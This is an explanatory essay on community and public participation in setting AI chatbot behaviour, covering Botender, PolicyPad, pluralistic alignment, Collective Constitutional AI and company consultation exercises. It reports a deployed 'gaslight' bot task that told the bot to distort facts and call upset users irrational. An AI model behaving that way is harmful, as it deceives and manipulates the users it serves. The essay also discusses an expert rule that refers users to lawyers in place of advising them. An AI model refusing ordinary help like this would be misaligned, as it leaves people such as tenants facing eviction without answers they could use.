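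In the second study, Botender ran on six real Discord servers for five days. Two of the servers belonged to groups of friends, and the other four belonged to a gaming community, an indie band's fans, a university research lab and a student club that runs hackathons. The 31 participants, three to six from each server, received $100 each. They had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks.

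Together the six groups made 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. The 69 include a greeting that comes with the software and appears in five groups' lists. Not counting the greeting, the band's fans and the hackathon club each deployed exactly the three tasks required. Some tasks could not have worked as written, because the bot receives only one message at a time and has no memory. For example, the gaming community told it to summarise the previous day's messages, and a group of friends told it to remember their plans.

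Thirty of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. The exception was an administrator who wanted to be able to remove a task without needing other people's votes. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.10 to the statement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture, and 6.31 to the usefulness of test cases for revealing improvements. The score for surfacing differences of opinion was lower, at 5.45, and some members of the smallest group said they had mostly agreed anyway.

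Participants said that 59 percent of their edits responded to specific cases and 37 percent to general issues. Botender had generated 95 percent of the saved cases. These figures partly reflect Botender's design, which required users to vote on at least one test case before saving an edit and automatically saved any generated case that received a vote. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the bots suited their servers better than ready-made ones would have.

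Botender's evidence on legitimacy is weaker still, because the people who rated the bots had also designed them. Only 31 of the six servers' 594 members took part in the design. Three upvotes are a majority in a group of five friends but represent less than 1 percent of the 429 members on the hackathon club's server. Botender gave participants real control, but most of the affected community was in much the same position as before, with a few active members deciding how the bot would treat everyone else.

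Local approval doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. One group of friends considered a "gaslight" task, which told the bot to distort facts and call upset users irrational. A participant said the group hesitated after seeing the test replies, and Kuo and colleagues cite this as an example of cases leading people to decide against a task. But their appendix lists it among the tasks the group deployed. The task may have been a joke that all five friends understood, but three votes could also approve it on a server full of strangers.

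Kuo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Botender does not warn users when two tasks conflict, and after users mark a reply as bad, someone still has to rewrite the instructions to improve them. The researchers do not know how the process would work with many more people making proposals, or in communities whose leaders prefer to decide alone.

### Experts writing for everyone else

General-purpose chatbots have no small community whose members could gather on a server. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to writing behaviour policies for these chatbots, but with professionals as participants. They first spent 15 weeks observing workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers, where nine mental health experts drafted rules for answering users in distress. They then built PolicyPad, a shared document linked to a chatbot that follows the current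 draft, and tested it with ten experts in mental health and twelve in law. Experts needed at least two years of experience with clients and an advanced degree, either completed or in progress.

Small groups wrote one part of a policy in PolicyPad and another in a simpler editor that also had a chatbot. They produced 40 novel statements with PolicyPad (51.9 percent of the statements they wrote with it) and 10 with the simpler editor (18.2 percent). A statement counted as novel if its idea was missing from a collection of existing policies, including those published by OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model did the first round of sorting, and two of the researchers made the final decisions. Their initial agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts from other groups rated the two sets of policies about equally important and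 agreed with them to about the same extent.

PolicyPad also suggested rules after experts edited a chatbot's reply, and the groups accepted every suggestion. One participant said the suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on". A language model therefore wrote some of the wording, although experts had indicated what they wanted.

The experts' rules drew on professional knowledge that most users lack. Several groups of lawyers wanted the chatbot to ask for essential details, such as the user's jurisdiction, before giving full advice. One group wrote that the chatbot should answer questions about what a person can do, but refer the person to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. That may be prudent, but it also protects lawyers' work. Feng and colleagues say that experts can use such policies to stop AI from imitating them. A tenant who faces eviction and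 cannot afford a lawyer might prefer an imperfect answer to a referral. No one in that position took part in the study, and the researchers leave wider participation to future work.

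## From one community to millions of users

Members of a Discord server can vote on their bot's behaviour because they share a place and can all see what the bot does there. People who use a general-purpose chatbot share no such place. They live under different laws, hold opposing moral and religious views, and rarely see the answers other people get. If good behaviour depends on local norms, which is Kuo's first premise, either the chatbot must behave differently for different people or somebody must choose between their norms.

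### Three meanings of pluralism

Research on pluralistic alignment offers several ways for a model to handle such differences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
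- A steerably pluralistic model faithfully answers from whichever view it is told to adopt.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

Suppose 60 percent of a city's residents want to ban private cars from the centre and 40 percent do not. An Overton pluralistic model would set out both positions in one reply, and might mention how much support each has. A steerable model would argue for the ban if a user asked for a cycling group's view and against it if the user asked for a shopkeeper's, regardless of the split in public opinion. A distributionally pluralistic model would support the ban in about 600 of 1,000 conversations and oppose it in the rest, so each user would hear only one side.

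Matching the distribution of public opinion does not maximise agreement with the public. A model that always supported the ban would agree with a randomly chosen resident 60 percent of the time, while the distributional model would agree 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who trains for agreement with the average person therefore has a reason to drop the minority's answer. Sorensen and colleagues similarly say that current training methods treat human variation as noise, and they report early evidence that these methods make models less distributionally pluralistic.

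Each form still requires someone to make a decision. If the range of reasonable answers is set too wide, the model presents fringe claims as if they deserved equal weight. Steering requires a list of permitted views, and broad labels can turn into stereotypes. A distributional model needs a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general model like ChatGPT should reflect but do not settle the question. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several perspectives, which an earlier system had to combine many models to do, but someone still has to decide which perspectives to include.

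Wikibench is the closest of Kuo's systems to the distributional form. It keeps every individual label, so a developer could compare a model with the spread of editors' views as well as with the primary label. Botender is a tool for steering. It produces one set of instructions per server, so two servers can direct the same underlying model to behave in opposite ways. PolicyCraft also settles on one rule per community, although its rules governed students rather than a model. Both systems allow for differences between communities, but members who disagree with their own community's rule still have to accept it.

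*Whose Alignment?* (2026) likewise treats differences between organisations as a matter of steering. But it reports that models in one domain were about equally accurate in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. Botender's users judge their bot by its replies to sample messages, so they could miss such a difference.

The three forms also describe a model's outputs, not who decided what those outputs should be. A company could use old survey data to match a population's opinions without giving anyone in that population a say, and a community could vote for a bot that presents only one opinion.

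### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the best-documented experiment in giving the public a say in a general-purpose model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible responses against a written list of principles and developers use its choices to train it further. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they replaced the company's list with a collective constitution, drawn from the public's votes.

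The team recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They did not match on race because the survey company could not track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions. They removed one suggestion, that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Today's AI agents can send emails, so the same suggestion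 would now raise a real policy question.

To choose among the 275, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated probability that a random member of group A would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for group B:

GAC = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B)

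If 90 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.45. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so about 76 percent of all people would support this statement, yet it would fall well short of the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. The researchers set the cut-off only by working down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

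*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe this process as a kind of majority rule. The formula gives a veto to a large bloc that votes differently on many issues. It does little to protect a small minority scattered across both groups, because a principle that 95 percent of each group supports scores 0.90, however badly it treats the other 5 percent.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

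The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more willing to answer some contentious factual questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On harmlessness, human raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons.

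Less intuitively, the public model reflected Americans' survey answers on politics slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, and a model that holds back opinions will not resemble a population that has many. What people want from an AI system is thus separate from what they believe, and a distributionally pluralistic model reflects only their beliefs.

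The experiment shows that a developer can turn public votes into a working model without making it noticeably less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also described a year later. They trained only one model on each constitution, so they could not tell whether the drop in bias came from the public's ideas or from the more positive wording. Participants did not deliberate with each other, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two popular principles conflict. When Anthropic announced its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

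### What companies asked the public in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI tried a different method for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. Ranking specific replies avoids one weakness of voting on principles, since people who agree that an AI should be "respectful" may want quite different replies.

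OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the rules.

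Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal reviews, the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

Anthropic has since moved away from short lists of principles. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents a long explanatory document as the company's own vision for Claude, and such a document would be much harder to put to a vote than 275 one-line statements. The company has also sought outside views in other ways. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned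 behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears about AI in general, but did not ask them to choose rules.

The most deliberative of these exercises involved six companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India read balanced briefing material, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups, according to *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if a person had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says such consultation helps companies understand what people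 expect, but it mentions no commitment to follow the results.

In all of these exercises, a company or its research partners chose the questions, and the participants' involvement ended before anyone decided what to do with the answers. The Wikipedia editors who used Wikibench could rewrite the question itself, as they did when they redefined damage. Members of a Discord server could notice a problem with their bot's behavior one day and change its instructions the next. Unlike a one-off sample, a standing community can learn from its mistakes. Its weakness is that its members select themselves, while the samples were meant to resemble a population.

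### No single community to ask

Community-driven AI might not be practical for a global model, even if everyone accepted the case for it. In *Participation versus Scale* (2024), Meg Young and colleagues describe a conflict between participatory methods, which depend on local engagement, and commercial AI, which depends on running the same system everywhere. Harini Suresh and colleagues go further in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), arguing that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for universal use.

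Their answer is to divide the work into layers, with the general model as the foundation. In the next layer, people in a field such as medicine or journalism develop shared norms and tools. In the top layer, affected communities shape particular applications. Kuo's projects fit this plan quite well. The mental health professionals and lawyers who used PolicyPad wrote rules for a field, and Botender's users shaped one application.

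Suresh and Kuo were also among the nine organisers of a workshop on AI governance in Yokohama at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The workshop proposal, *Sociotechnical AI Governance* by Feng, Pang and colleagues, set out four challenges: anticipating serious risks, identifying where to act and who should lead, designing tools, and evaluating whether they work. It left open the question of who should lead, which may have different answers in different contexts.

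Companies already use a form of layering. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, explains that Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of operators (the businesses and developers who build on the model), and operators' instructions above users'. A Discord community that wrote instructions for a bot running on Claude would be in the operator's position and could set local rules within Anthropic's limits.

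Layering is a good answer for communities that run their own version of a system. It does not help people who use a chatbot without such a community. They get the company's default settings, which somebody still has to choose for everyone.

Another proposal is to save people's time by having AI agents deliberate for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) explores such a system. It could include far more people, but it might lose much of what made discussion useful in Kuo's studies, where participants revised rules and judgements in response to cases and facts that others raised. An agent can report what its user thinks now, but it has to guess how the user would respond to a new argument.

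Young and colleagues are more hopeful about people doing the work themselves. They point out that companies spent heavily to make AI work at scale, and argue that participation needs comparable investment in lasting institutions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* announced a modest step in that direction, a plan to turn the project's international surveys, the Global Dialogues, into permanent infrastructure in 2026.

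### Who is missing

Volunteers are often unlike the people they are supposed to represent, and the worst affected may be the hardest to reach. Kuo's studies had this problem with newcomers to Wikipedia and with unhoused people who avoid services. OpenAI's exercise required participants to read English, and Anthropic's interviews reached only people who already used Claude, although someone can lose a job to AI without ever having used it.

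The usual remedies are random selection and targeted recruitment. Random selection stops enthusiasts from dominating, but it can easily miss a small group. If a system harms a group that makes up one in 200 people, a random sample of 1,000 will include about five of its members, and a citizens' assembly of 150 has a 47 percent chance of including none. Targeted recruitment can find these people, as the housing study did with the help of trusted service providers, but it requires the organisers to decide in advance who counts as affected. A process for a general-purpose model probably needs both, with a random sample to set priorities and separate sessions for groups at particular risk.

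### When a community agrees on something harmful

Consensus can hide a minority's objections, and a united community can still harm people outside it. A server's members could vote for a bot that insults newcomers, and almost all of the public could approve a principle that badly hurts a few people.

Recording dissent, as Wikibench does, is a partial answer. The companies have done less with disagreement. OpenAI focused on the preferences its participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, though it acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone. It has raised the possibility of several defaults for people with different values, which would make its models more steerable.

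A record does not protect anybody by itself, so local rules also need limits that no vote can override, such as a ban on harassment. The public currently has the least say over these limits. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt suggested changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. This is reasonable because rights are supposed to hold against majorities. But an AI company writes and interprets its own limits, whereas national constitutions usually leave the interpretation of rights to courts independent of the government.

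### Participation without power

Some critics think participation can do harm when it changes nothing. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), call it "participation-washing" when an organisation asks people for their views and then uses having asked to justify what it wanted to do anyway. Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Power to the People?* (2022), also warn that powerful organisations can co-opt participation. They contrast this with cases such as a Māori effort to build speech technology from recordings that the community controls.

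The criticism applies to much of the work described here. OpenAI lists greater legitimacy as a key goal of its public input but makes every decision itself, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. The distinction also matters in Kuo's research, because instructors made the final decisions on the policies that students drafted with PolicyCraft.

Consulting people is still better than not asking them, provided it leaves a public record. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what the company did. A stronger remedy would be to agree in advance to let participants make a specific decision. For example, a company could promise to adopt any principle that passes an agreed threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. Botender's three-upvote rule does this on a small scale.

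In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly could choose its own questions, including whether companies should build a system at all, a question none of the company exercises put to a vote. It would still depend on those companies and governments to carry out its decisions.
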